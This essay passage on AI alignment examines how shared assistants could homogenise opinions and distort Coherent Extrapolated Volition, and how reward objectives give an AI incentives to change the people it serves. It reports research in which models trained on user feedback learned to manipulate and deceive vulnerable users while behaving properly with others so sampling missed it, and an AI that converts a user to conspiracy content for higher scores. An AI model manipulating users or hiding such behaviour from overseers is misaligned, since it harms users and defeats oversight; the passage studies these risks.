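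Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, since trusts just above 0.1 are enough for 100 people. With millions of users, tiny amounts of trust would be enough if trust didn't fall as the group grew. But they add in a footnote that people tend to scale down their trust in larger groups, and an AI might do the same. If it averaged its users, giving each a trust of 1/(N − 1), the round-trip factor would equal λ₂ whatever the size of the group, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than their own evidence. A large user base alone therefore can't show that a real system is above the threshold. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that fact-checking, and abilities that an AI doesn't get from human data, could pull the system away from lock-in.

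### A hundred simulated people

To see whether something similar happens with opinions in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues ran a simulation in which a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both 100 simulated people and the authority they consulted. The topics came from *r/ChangeMyView*, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. One was whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the authority read the simulated people's opinions and gave its own, and the people then revised theirs. Another model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

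Opinions about Ginsburg started in two camps, with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly all were close to 0.9. On all four topics the group ended near 0.9 or 0.1, and the result held across eight runs.

The instructions may have produced much of this. They told agents that the authority had expertise, required them to take an unambiguous stance, and forbade them to call the issue complex. In the published transcripts, the authority read five opinions at a time and was told to pick the one that best represented its own view. Repeated copying from small samples can make a group uniform by chance. The ends of the scale weren't always extreme either. One end of the Ginsburg scale was the fairly mild view that staying was a personal choice and doesn't diminish her legacy.

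Qiu and colleagues report that they discarded an earlier simulation for a similar reason. Its simulated users and AI tutor maintained a shared list of 100 statements, and in two of three runs a single topic took over the list. The effect disappeared when they stopped cutting the list back to 100 items.

Language models may also be poor stand-ins for people. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions before and after reading Reddit comments, and had six models imitate each person. The models changed their opinions more often than the people did, but by smaller steps, and mostly drifted towards neutral. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) also found that people change their beliefs less than the models that simulate them. Such differences could add up over 200 rounds.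 The simulation shows that this kind of loop can produce agreement among language models under certain instructions, but it is weak evidence about whether people would also come to agree, or how fast.

### What ChatGPT users wrote about

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in real use. WildChat is a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, which people could use for free if they agreed to share what they wrote. The version the researchers used has 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over a year. They removed 97,809 that looked mostly automated.

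They used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, then arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad groups near the root. Their main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. To measure diversity, they took random pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch that contained both. The larger these branches, the more diverse the messages. The diversity score ranges from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are all unrelated.

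Qiu and colleagues first tested whether diversity fell over time. It fell among people using GPT-4, but among people using GPT-3.5-turbo it rose significantly on the main measure and on two of the other five. They suggest that users may have been discovering more things to do with the models. They also consider whether people moved specialised work from one model to the other, but doubt that this explains the difference for value-laden concepts.

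They then tested whether the trend bent downwards when the site switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on the date of a switch suggests that the new version contributed to it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches for which they had data. Results on the other measures were mostly similar, but less clear for the last GPT-3.5-turbo switch.

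A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for differences between them. All six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after new versions, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure was not one of them (p = 0.07). Qiu and colleagues call this moderate support for their second hypothesis and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

Even a clear drop would not show that people had come to agree. The measure covers what people write about, and two users who argue for and against the death penalty mention many of the same concepts. A drop could also occur because a new version is better at certain tasks and people use it more for those. The data also don't show whether anyone had become harder to persuade with new evidence, which is what lock-in means.

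The people in WildChat are unusual, too. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a larger version of the dataset with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat users most resembled the heaviest Copilot users. Individual habits barely changed in either group, and the larger trends among Copilot users came from newcomers with different habits. Each Copilot user's range of tasks and subjects narrowed by roughly 10 to 30% over time, while light and moderate WildChat users explored more. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) adds that nearly 95% of users in the larger dataset had only one conversation, and that knowing others would see their conversations may have affected what they wrote.

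A fall in diversity across the whole site could therefore reflect a change in who was using it. Looking for sudden bends in the trend rules out a gradual change in users as the cause, but not a new version that immediately attracts different people. The analysis of individual users handles this problem better, but its results are weaker.

### Other models of a shared AI

In a later model, a shared AI sometimes helps people learn. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) assume that each person starts with one piece of evidence and then repeatedly averages acquaintances' opinions with the AI's output. The AI learns from a weighted average of everyone's opinions. People average reports rather than adding up their precisions, so the AI can't inflate anyone's confidence, but it changes whose evidence counts most in the final consensus.

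In this model, whether the AI can reliably improve the consensus across different kinds of social network depends on how quickly it relearns people's opinions. Some ranges of training weights work if it updates slowly enough, but no reasonable range does if it updates too fast. Several local AIs, each trained on a nearby group or a particular topic, improve learning in every setting the model covers. Replacing them with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic.

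Qiu and colleagues are less hopeful about dividing people up, because they think an AI personalised to each user would only create many small echo chambers. In their formula, though, the threshold for one person with a separate AI is λ₁λ₂ = 1. To reach it, Joan and her AI would have to trust each other about as much as they trust themselves, instead of a tenth as much. Separate assistants would also be less likely to make everyone wrong in the same direction. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) shows when personalised models preserve differences between authors' writing styles that a shared model can reduce.

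An AI can have this kind of effect without learning from people. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models a fixed AI that slightly biases the messages people send each other. In the model, the bias grows as people influence one another. So agreement among users could come from a shared assistant even if its developer never retrained it.

Labelling where evidence came from can help a great deal. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, gave two small language models reports that stated whether each contained a new observation or passed on an old one. After ordinary training on this task, eight repeats of one observation still shifted the models' answers by about one unit of log-odds, enough to move a probability from 50% to 73%. A training method that taught them to ignore repeats while still responding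 to new observations reduced the shift by about 90%. It also worked in a simulated loop where greater confidence in the AI led people to repeat its reports more often. But Huang and colleagues supplied the labels and treat finding out where a report came from as a separate problem. Developers who train on ordinary conversations usually have no such labels.

Nobody has yet observed the whole loop in people, in which AI makes their output more alike and that output then trains the next AI. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes this case as unstudied. The first half has better support, since the co-writing experiments found that biased assistants shift opinions, at least briefly.

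### From facts to wishes

Unlike the lake's depth, a wish may have no true value that anyone can measure again. If 100 people want different things for their town, they aren't all trying to discover the average of their wishes, and Joan's wish is at best indirect evidence of what her neighbour wants. So the theorem doesn't apply to volition, and we have no reason to expect a threshold at exactly (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1.

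One could treat each person's volition as a separate unknown quantity. There might be a fact about what Joan would want if she knew more and thought better, and her reflection would measure it, as soundings measure the depth of a lake. Unlike a sounding, though, reflection can change the thing it measures. There may also be questions about what she would want that nothing about her settles yet.

An AI can also be wrong about how many people reached a wish independently, whether or not a wish can be false. This matters for CEV because Yudkowsky gives a wish more weight when more people share it and hold it firmly, and less when more people actively disagree. A shared assistant could lead more people to adopt a wish, make them surer of it, and reduce the number who object.

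### Sixty people out of a hundred

Suppose a town of 100 people has to decide what to do with a disused railway line. Sixty want a footpath and 40 want a tram service. Of the 60, 20 had wanted a footpath for years. The other 40 had no firm wish until they asked the assistant that everyone in town uses, and it recommended the footpath. An AI that wants to know what the town wants could count in several ways:

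| Wishes the AI counts | Footpath | Trams | No settled wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| All present wishes | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Only wishes the assistant did not produce | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Also those that people would keep after learning how they got them (say, 25 of the 40) | 45 | 40 | 15 |

The first count treats the assistant's recommendation as 40 separate wishes. The second seems too strict, because some of the 40 may have thought the matter over and made the wish their own. The third applies the test that suited Nora's opinion about the death penalty. Its figure of 25 is invented, and the AI couldn't find the real one by asking people what they wanted, since all 60 would give the same answer. In this sense the assistant has diluted the town's volition by making each person's stated wish weaker evidence.

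The AI may need to divide the recommendation into parts, as with Nora's essay. It can check a claim that a footpath would cost half as much as trams, but it should attribute a priority such as quiet over convenience only to the people who would stand by it.

Suppose the developer trains next year's assistant on what people in the town say. The new assistant finds that 60% of them favour the footpath, recommends it more firmly, and persuades 10 of the people who wanted trams. The count is now 70 to 30, although nobody has learned anything new about the railway line. If the AI treats the larger majority as confirming the earlier one, it makes the same mistake as the AI at the lake.

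Yudkowsky's proposal partly protects against this. He wants it to be easier to counter coherence than to create it, and he requires less consensus to prevent something than to steer people into a specific future. Forty people who strongly want trams might therefore stop the AI from building the footpath. But this protection weakens each time the assistant persuades another objector.

A defender of CEV could reply that the AI is meant to count extrapolated wishes, not present ones. With a detailed model of every mind in the town, it could see how the recommendation had affected each person and work out who would keep the wish. This is a good answer for the ideal version of the proposal, but it helps much less if the AI has to infer people's wishes from conversations and ratings that it has already influenced. Qiu and colleagues say that current alignment methods treat human feedback as something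 an AI can't influence.

A respected neighbour might have persuaded the same 40 people at a public meeting, and few would say that their wishes no longer counted. But she wouldn't then have tallied the town's wishes and treated the 40 people she had persuaded as independent evidence that she was right.

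## Serving a person the AI has changed: the example of Bob

An AI can make a similar mistake with a single person. If its goal is to win someone's approval and it can also change what they approve of, changing them may be easier than serving them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal model of this problem and uses it to compare eight answers to which version of the person the AI should serve.

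### A person whose evaluations can change

Researchers usually model an AI that acts step by step as a *Markov decision process*. In each situation the AI chooses an action, the situation changes, and a *reward function* gives the step a score. The AI looks for the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. Researchers who use the scores to represent a person's preferences are assuming that those preferences never change.

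Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP) has a separate reward function for each *cognitive state* the person can be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The model has five parts, which they illustrate with a man called Bob:

| Symbol | Meaning | In Bob's case |
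|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the outside world | Only one, so it can be ignored |
| Θ | The person's possible cognitive states, each written θ | Original Bob and converted Bob, a conspiracy theorist |
| A | The AI's possible actions | Show Bob conspiracy content, or do nothing |
| T | The probability of each next state and cognitive state, given the present ones and the action | The content converts Bob or keeps him converted, and doing nothing returns him to his original state or leaves him there |
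| R_θ | The score that a person in cognitive state θ gives each action | See the next table |

The two versions of Bob score the actions very differently:

| | Conspiracy content | Nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Converted Bob | 100 | −100 |

Each version of Bob also has preferences about what the AI should do if he changes. Original Bob wants it never to show him conspiracy content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while converted Bob wants it always to show him that content, even if he loses interest. No policy is best by both versions' scores, and Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous*.

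### Why the AI learns to convert Bob

It seems natural to let Bob judge each step as he is at that step, since he is the one living through it. Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*. The AI maximises the sum of R_θₜ over all the steps, where θₜ is Bob's cognitive state when step *t* begins. Original Bob therefore judges the first piece of conspiracy content and gives it −100, but converted Bob judges the second and gives it 100. Starting with original Bob, the totals are:

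| Number of steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 3 × 10 = 30 | −100 + 2 × 100 = 100 |
| 10 | 10 × 10 = 100 | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 |

In each row, no mixture of the two actions does better than the higher total. An AI that plans two steps ahead leaves Bob alone, but one that plans three or more converts him. His initial dislike lowers the total only once, and the AI makes up the loss in later steps because Bob is then easier to please.

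This doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. For a class of models in which the change is permanent and nothing happens by chance, Carroll and colleagues prove that the AI will always change the person if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person can give higher average scores in the long run.

Even if the scores are right, they show that Bob is better off converted only if we can compare one version's scores with the other's, which is doubtful. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the original person scores the AI's inaction 5 and its influence 0, while the changed person scores them 25 and 20. Both would rather the AI did nothing. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns the AI 50, but influencing the person at every step except the last earns it 185, because the changed person scores both options higher.

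Language models can learn to behave like Bob's AI. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive the users for better ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else. A developer who looked at a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

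### Serving only the original Bob

The obvious remedy is to ask Bob for his preferences at the start and ignore any later change. Over ten steps, the original Bob scores inaction at 100 and conspiracy content at −1,000, so the AI leaves him alone.

But if Bob is already converted when the AI first asks what he wants, showing him conspiracy content scores 1,000 and doing nothing scores −1,000, so the AI keeps showing it to him. If he loses interest, the AI converts him again, against his present wishes, because it still uses the preferences he had when it first asked. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking him again every so often may not help, since converted Bob will say he wants to stay as he is.

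Many people's first recorded preferences will be like converted Bob's in that another system may already have shaped them. If Nora had changed assistants the day after she wrote her essay, the new one would have taken her leaning towards abolishing the death penalty as her starting position.

Serving initial preferences can also change the person who held them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He does nothing about it, but his AI could motivate him. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps pushing even after it is clear that he hates it, because only the earlier Derek's opinion counts.

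### The eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these two. The table shows what each would have the AI do with Bob:

| Objective | Whose scores count | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob as he is at each step | Converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Myopic | Bob as he is now, for the next step only | Leaves original Bob alone and keeps converted Bob converted |
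| Final | Bob as he is at the end | Converts him |
| Initial | Bob as he was at the start | Keeps him as it found him |
| Privileged | One version that the designer picks | Whatever that version wants |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been without the AI | Leaves original Bob alone |
| Constrained real-time | Bob as he is at each step, but the AI may not alter how he develops | Nothing |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob that could come about | Nothing |

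*Present Bob.* Real-time reward resembles the goal of recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time. A *myopic* AI optimises only for the next step, so it has no incentive to accept Bob's initial −100. But some influence raises reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click today but makes users trust the recommendations less later, and a myopic system optimises only for the click. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. If a system chooses each video by predicting how long the whole session will last, and its developers keep retraining it on the results, it can end up with much the same strategy as one that plans ahead.

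*Final Bob.* This rule lets the last version of Bob judge everything, on the grounds that people often understand things better in hindsight. It is the most permissive rule for an AI that can influence people. Even with one step left, the AI does best to convert Bob, because the converted Bob who judges that step gives it 100, whereas original Bob would give inaction only 10. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its finished answers. A flattering or falsely confident answer may have won the rater over before the rater scores it.

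The designer can pick one version of Bob and let him judge everything. Carroll and colleagues put CEV in this group, although nobody could actually become its idealised person. The rule works if the designer picks well, but it doesn't help the designer choose. It can also lead the AI to turn the chosen version into someone else, as when serving Derek's ambition produces a man who hates being a poet.

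ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, lets the AI follow a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as inaction. Among those policies, the AI picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. Original Bob vetoes all conspiracy content, so the AI does nothing. The rule does permit some influence. In another of their examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

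Constrained real-time reward is about as cautious. It lets the AI satisfy Bob's current preferences, provided that he develops exactly as he would have without it. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examine, the AI can meet that condition only by doing nothing.

They also doubt that any formula based on the scores alone could always give the right answer. In an appendix, they give a case with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10, while energised Diana scores them at 100 and −100. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but any rule that uses only the numbers must treat them alike. To distinguish the two cases, a designer needs more information, such as how each change came about.

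### Bob as he would have been without the AI

*Natural shifts reward* comes closest to asking how a change came about. It lets Bob change, but it judges the AI by the man he would have become without it. Carroll and colleagues assume that there is a policy of inaction. The AI forecasts how likely Bob would be to be in each cognitive state at each step under that policy. It then scores what it actually does by the average of those versions' scores, weighted by their probabilities:

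> total = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ, if the AI does nothing) × R_θ(what the AI does at step *t*)

In the original example, Bob stays as he is if the AI does nothing. Only original Bob's scores count, and the AI gains nothing by converting him. If he would have changed anyway, through age or a new job, the AI can follow the change instead of holding him to what he wanted at the start.

The averaging can have an odd result when the forecast is uncertain. Suppose a friend of Bob's is a conspiracy theorist, and without the AI there is a 40% chance that the friend would have converted him by next month. That month's scores are:

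- showing conspiracy content: 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = −20
- doing nothing: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34

The AI would show Bob the content, raising his chance of conversion from 40% to 100%, even though he would more likely have stayed as he was without it. Converted Bob's preferences outweigh original Bob's because converted Bob objects so strongly to inaction. With these numbers, the AI would show the content whenever Bob's chance of converting without it is above about 35%.

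Carroll and colleagues point out other weaknesses in the standard. Without the AI, Derek would have gone on dreaming of poetry, so the standard still favors pushing him into a life he will hate. People who had never seen clickbait would still click on it, so the AI keeps serving it to them however disappointed they become. The standard also stops the AI from giving weight to what people would value only after its help, so Diana's trainer leaves her on the sofa, and a tutor or therapist would have to aim at what the student or patient would have wanted without any lessons or treatment.

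Another problem is deciding when the forecast should begin. Carroll and colleagues also consider an AI that makes a new plan at every step, starting from Bob as he is then. Suppose Bob is already converted, perhaps because of an earlier mistake by the same AI. Converted Bob judges the present step, so showing him content scores 100 and inaction scores −100. In the forecast, he would be his old self by the next step, so the AI plans to stop then. But showing him content now keeps him converted, so the AI faces the same choice each time it plans again and never stops.

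This is self-counting in a single person. With each new forecast, the AI treats its past influence as part of who Bob naturally is. It could avoid this by keeping the forecast it made before it first influenced him. But after several years, that forecast would probably reflect few of the changes in Bob that the AI didn't cause.

It is also unclear what "without the AI" means outside a simple model. A recommender system has to show something, so its designers must choose a default. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues use ordinary news as the default and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. For short experiments, a control group gives a good answer, at least for averages. The people who wrote about the death penalty without an assistant show how the others' opinions would probably have developed, but there is no control group to show how one man would have developed over the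 last ten years without the AI.

The extended mind thesis makes this even harder, because removing Otto's assistant would take away his own resolve to leave his paintings to the school as well as an outside influence. A fairer comparison would leave him the notes he dictated and remove only the assistant's summaries and advice. So a designer has to decide what belongs to Otto before the forecast can begin, and the model doesn't help with that decision.

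### Removing the reward for changing Bob

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) had earlier described a way to build a similar comparison into training, to avoid having to specify which preferences people ought to have. They call something *delicate* if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are one example.

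An action can affect the AI's reward along several causal paths. Showing Bob conspiracy content affects it directly, because he likes or dislikes what he sees. It also has an indirect effect, because it changes Bob, and changed Bob gives different scores later. A *path-specific objective* counts the direct effect and leaves out the effect that runs through the delicate thing. To score a possible action, the AI:

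1. takes a default action for comparison, such as doing nothing;
2. estimates what Bob's preferences would be after the default action;
3. works out the reward for the action it is considering, with Bob's preferences held at those estimated values.

The AI maximises U(*a*, Z_*ā*) instead of U(*a*, Z_*a*), where *a* is the action under consideration, *ā* is the default and Z stands for Bob's preferences. Three steps of conspiracy content, which earned 100 under real-time reward, now earn −300 because original Bob's preferences apply throughout. Inaction still earns 30. The AI can still convert Bob, but what converted Bob enjoys no longer adds to its reward.

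Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent earns a reward of 1 for taking the long path and 10 for taking the short one. Someone is standing on the short path, but the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent would push the person and take the short path. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent calculates as if the person will stay in the way whatever it does, so it takes the long path.

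If the person is already in the river, the agent takes the short path, which seems reasonable if they slipped. But Farquhar and colleagues also test an agent that acts at random 10% of the time, and it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes advantage of that. The comparison starts from the present situation, as it did when Bob's AI kept making new plans. An AI that had converted Bob by mistake would have no reason to undo it and could benefit from it.

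The default can come from a trusted policy, from a rule about how people's preferences usually change, or from their preferences now. Farquhar and colleagues consider a trusted policy the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of what would have happened. They show that for effects over more than one step, experiments alone can't determine the quantity the AI is supposed to maximise, so designers need further assumptions. These assumptions are easier to justify in a simulation than with real people.

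### Influence without an incentive

An AI that has no incentive to change people may still change them. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in the topics they saw, and those who got good recommendations came back more often. An ordinary system gradually encouraged predictable users and made their tastes more predictable. Path-specific objectives slowed this drift with little loss of accuracy under all three defaults.

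Users' tastes kept drifting, however. The system no longer gained from changing those tastes, but it still showed users what they liked, and that made them like it more. Even random recommendations changed users a little.

Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate thing is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a thing to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and encounter many different influences. But they also imagine a user for whom the most interesting content is radicalising. An AI whose only objective is to interest this user will radicalise them, even though the change does nothing for that objective.

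The co-writing experiments give some reason to doubt that opinions are stable in this sense. The assistants argued for one side because of a hidden instruction, and participants' opinions shifted even though nobody rewarded the assistants for changing them. An assistant that favored the same side because of its training data would presumably have the same effect, and a path-specific objective would not prevent it.

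For this reason Carroll and colleagues use the word "incentive" more broadly. In their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it makes the person develop differently than they would if the AI did nothing, whether or not the AI benefits from the difference. This includes the recommender's side effects. Constrained real-time reward rules out such influence, but it would also rule out most of what makes an AI useful. For example, if Fred wants box A and the AI tells him that the diamond is in B, his evaluation of the boxes changes. Carroll and colleagues think that changes in belief should generally not count as changes in a person's reward function, but that present methods of learning what people want can't reliably tell the two apart.

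### Newer proposals

A training method from Google DeepMind, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), also removes the incentive to change people now for the sake of later reward. It trains an agent only on the reward for its next action and an overseer's estimate of how useful that action will be in future. The estimate must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. Bob's AI would then get no reward from Bob's enthusiasm after his conversion, and an overseer who foresaw the conversion would rate the first exposure lower.

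They prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive. It may do best by making a bad action sound good, and the method can't stop a chatbot from telling users what they want to hear. The agent may also perform worse, because it won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't understand. If Bob is the overseer, one persuasive message might be enough to win his approval.

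In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) reply to Carroll and colleagues, objecting that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues had already accepted this, though Taylor's case shows exceptions. Kanwal and Tran mainly argue that people form preferences partly through using tools and talking to others, so a useful AI can't avoid influencing them. They would let the AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within several limits. One restricts how far and how fast the AI may shift the person's preferences, compared with a baseline. Another restricts conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. A third requires that the person not regret how things went, judging by their preferences at the end.

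This is more realistic than a ban on influence, but the limit on regret has the same flaw as final reward, because converted Bob regrets nothing. The limit on inner conflict may not protect him either, since a thoroughly converted Bob could be more at peace with himself than a half-converted one. So Bob depends mostly on the limit on the size and speed of the shift. That limit needs a baseline, and it is hard to decide what Bob would have been like otherwise. Somebody also has to set the permitted amount. The limit might not separate a patient teacher from a propagandist, since both could move him equally far. Kanwal and Tran describe their mathematics as a starting point and haven't tested it on people.

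Carroll and colleagues' comparison of Bob and Diana suggests that the amount of change matters less than its cause. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) takes this view of moral preferences. It argues that an AI should follow legitimate changes and might ignore illegitimate ones, and that developers have to understand the mechanism behind a change to know which kind it is. If someone's later answers differ because they have thought the question through, the AI should go by those. This is close to Christman's test of how a desire arose. But people's answers would also seem well considered after what *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls *preference laundering*, in which a system moves people's preferences towards its owner's interests while appearing to serve them.

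Tests of current assistants tend to use a simpler standard. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) marks down assistants that steer users away from their stated values, even subtly, such as by offering counterarguments they didn't ask for. On its own, this rule would protect converted Bob's new values as firmly as his old ones. But the benchmark also marks down assistants that fail to correct factual errors. If converted Bob said that the moon landings were faked, a good assistant would have to correct him, but it would leave any rethinking of his values to him.

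## What to extrapolate and what to leave out: Fred with an assistant

Bob had one recognisable self before the AI changed him and another afterwards. Someone who has used an assistant for half a lifetime may have no such dividing line. In the 2004 essay on CEV, Fred has to choose between two boxes and has no assistant. Suppose he has had one for twenty years, and it has contributed three things to his choice:

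- *A fact.* The assistant found out that the diamond is in box B. Fred never memorised this, because he can always ask again.
- *A valuation.* Fred used not to care about jewellery. The assistant often spoke well of diamonds, and he now thinks they are worth wanting for their own sake.
- *A resolve.* One winter Fred and the assistant talked for many evenings about his sister, who had nursed their parents while he was abroad. He decided that if he ever got a diamond, he would give it to her. The assistant has a full record of these talks, but Fred remembers only that they happened.

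A different and far more powerful AI now has to extrapolate Fred's volition.

### Three starting points

If the AI starts from *Fred's brain alone*, it has to supply the fact that the diamond is in box B, which it knows but doesn't find there. It does find the valuation. Fred got the taste from the assistant, but it is now in his brain like any other taste, so leaving the assistant out of the starting point doesn't leave out its influence. The resolve is mostly missing. The AI finds affection for his sister and some guilt, which might lead him to give her the diamond, give her something else or do nothing.

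If the AI starts from *Fred's brain with the assistant*, it finds all three. The resolve is one of Fred's wants, along with his reasons for it, and it stands unless something in the extrapolation defeats it. The valuation is also in a stronger position, because the assistant is part of the extrapolated Fred's thinking, and its leaning affects how he reconsiders whether diamonds are worth wanting.

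The AI could also start from *Fred with the assistant as a companion*, someone he grew up with, like his sister. This reading relies on the phrase *had grown up farther together*. Yudkowsky wrote it about human beings, and argued for extrapolating their interactions because this brings the extrapolation closer to reality and captures social forces that make people nicer. Both reasons could apply to an assistant, since the talks that winter made Fred kinder to his sister. As a companion, the assistant can remind him of his resolve, but the views of his sister and friends about diamonds also count. The AI might even leave out the constant praise of diamonds, as a social dynamic not worth extrapolating.

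| Starting point | The diamond is in box B | Diamonds are worth wanting | Give the diamond to his sister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain alone | Missing, but the AI supplies it | Present, and Fred reviews it by himself | Mostly missing, so he would have to decide again |
| Brain with the assistant | Present | Present, and the assistant takes part in the review | Present, and stands until something defeats it |
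| Assistant as companion | The companion or the AI supplies it | Present, and the assistant is one voice among several | The companion reminds him, and he can renew it or not |

Every extrapolation arrives at box B, so the initial difference in the fact disappears. The valuation starts out the same but may end up different, depending on who takes part in reviewing it. Only the resolve depends directly on where Fred's mind stops, which determines whether his sister has to wait for him to make up his mind again.

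If the assistant is Fred's companion, it influences him but has no vote, because Arbital limits the extrapolation to human beings who are alive now. Their extrapolated volitions can include anyone else later. But if the assistant is part of Fred, its leanings enter the extrapolation through his vote and the votes of everyone else who uses the same product.

An AI that starts from Fred's brain alone can still learn about his past. When Yudkowsky explains why Fred's plan to kill Steve isn't part of his volition, the AI discovers the hatred behind the plan by looking at the history of Fred's mind-state. From the same history, it would learn about the evenings Fred spent talking about his sister and how his taste for diamonds slowly grew. The AI would still have to decide whether the resolve is only evidence about an earlier Fred or something he wants now.

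### Asking Fred what to include

Yudkowsky's rule is that a person's extrapolated volition should take into account only the desires and aspects of personality that the person would want it to. The AI therefore determines whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition before it works out what his extrapolated volition is.

There is a good reason for that order. Suppose the AI first worked out where Fred's love of diamonds would lead, and then asked the extrapolated Fred whether to count it. By then he might own a large collection and have mostly jewellers as friends. He would probably say yes, but only because the AI had already let the desire shape him.

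An advantage of the rule is that it doesn't reject a wish merely because it came from outside. Fred can keep what his parents taught him and his resolve about his sister while disowning his taste for diamonds, or do the reverse. But his wish to include a desire is also a wish, so we can ask whether he wants to include that one too, and so on. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes structural responses to this regress, such as Frankfurt's, from procedural ones, such as Christman's and Mele's, in which a desire's history also matters. Yudkowsky's question is structural in form because it is about what Fred wants to include, not where his answer came from.

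That leaves a gap. Suppose Fred once asked the assistant what kind of man he was. It told him he was a lover of beautiful things and that this was the truest part of him, and he has believed it ever since. When the AI asks whether to include his love of diamonds, he says of course it should, because that's who he is. The valuation passes only because the assistant that produced it also produced Fred's answer. If the AI treats that answer as independent support, it is self-counting on the assistant's behalf.

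People sometimes accept an AI's account of what they value. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes a study in which 20 participants compared a chart of the values they had reported with one that a language model had inferred. Five preferred the model's chart. The two charts agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of about 0.58), so at least some of the five were probably setting aside part of what they had said about themselves. They may have been right to do so, and the sample is small. But 13 of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values, and people who believe that may be more willing to accept its account of their own.

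Regret wouldn't reliably expose the problem either. Sharma and colleagues found that most of the Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs went on believing them and expressed no regret. If an AI had asked those users whether to include the beliefs, they would presumably have said yes.

Fred's answer started with the assistant, but that is not enough reason to leave it out. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) argues that authenticity involves understanding oneself and acting on desires one reflectively endorses, and that other people help with both. Nobody is born with second-order desires. Brown imagines a frustrated lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She works out that she wants to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer.

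Brown also thinks recommendations are most useful when people understand why they are getting them. The colleague asked a question and left the lawyer to answer it, whereas Fred's assistant gave him an answer without reasons and may have relied on little more than what he had looked at in shops. The assistant could show him this and ask whether he still sees himself the same way. Like Christman's test, this works only if the assistant hasn't also shaped what he considers a good reason.

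### Iterating without going in circles

Yudkowsky rules out one way of improving on Fred's answer. Using a made-up word, he writes, "You cannot ask what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier." Likewise, the AI can't ask what Fred would include if exactly the right desires were already included, because it would have to know which desires those are to ask the question.

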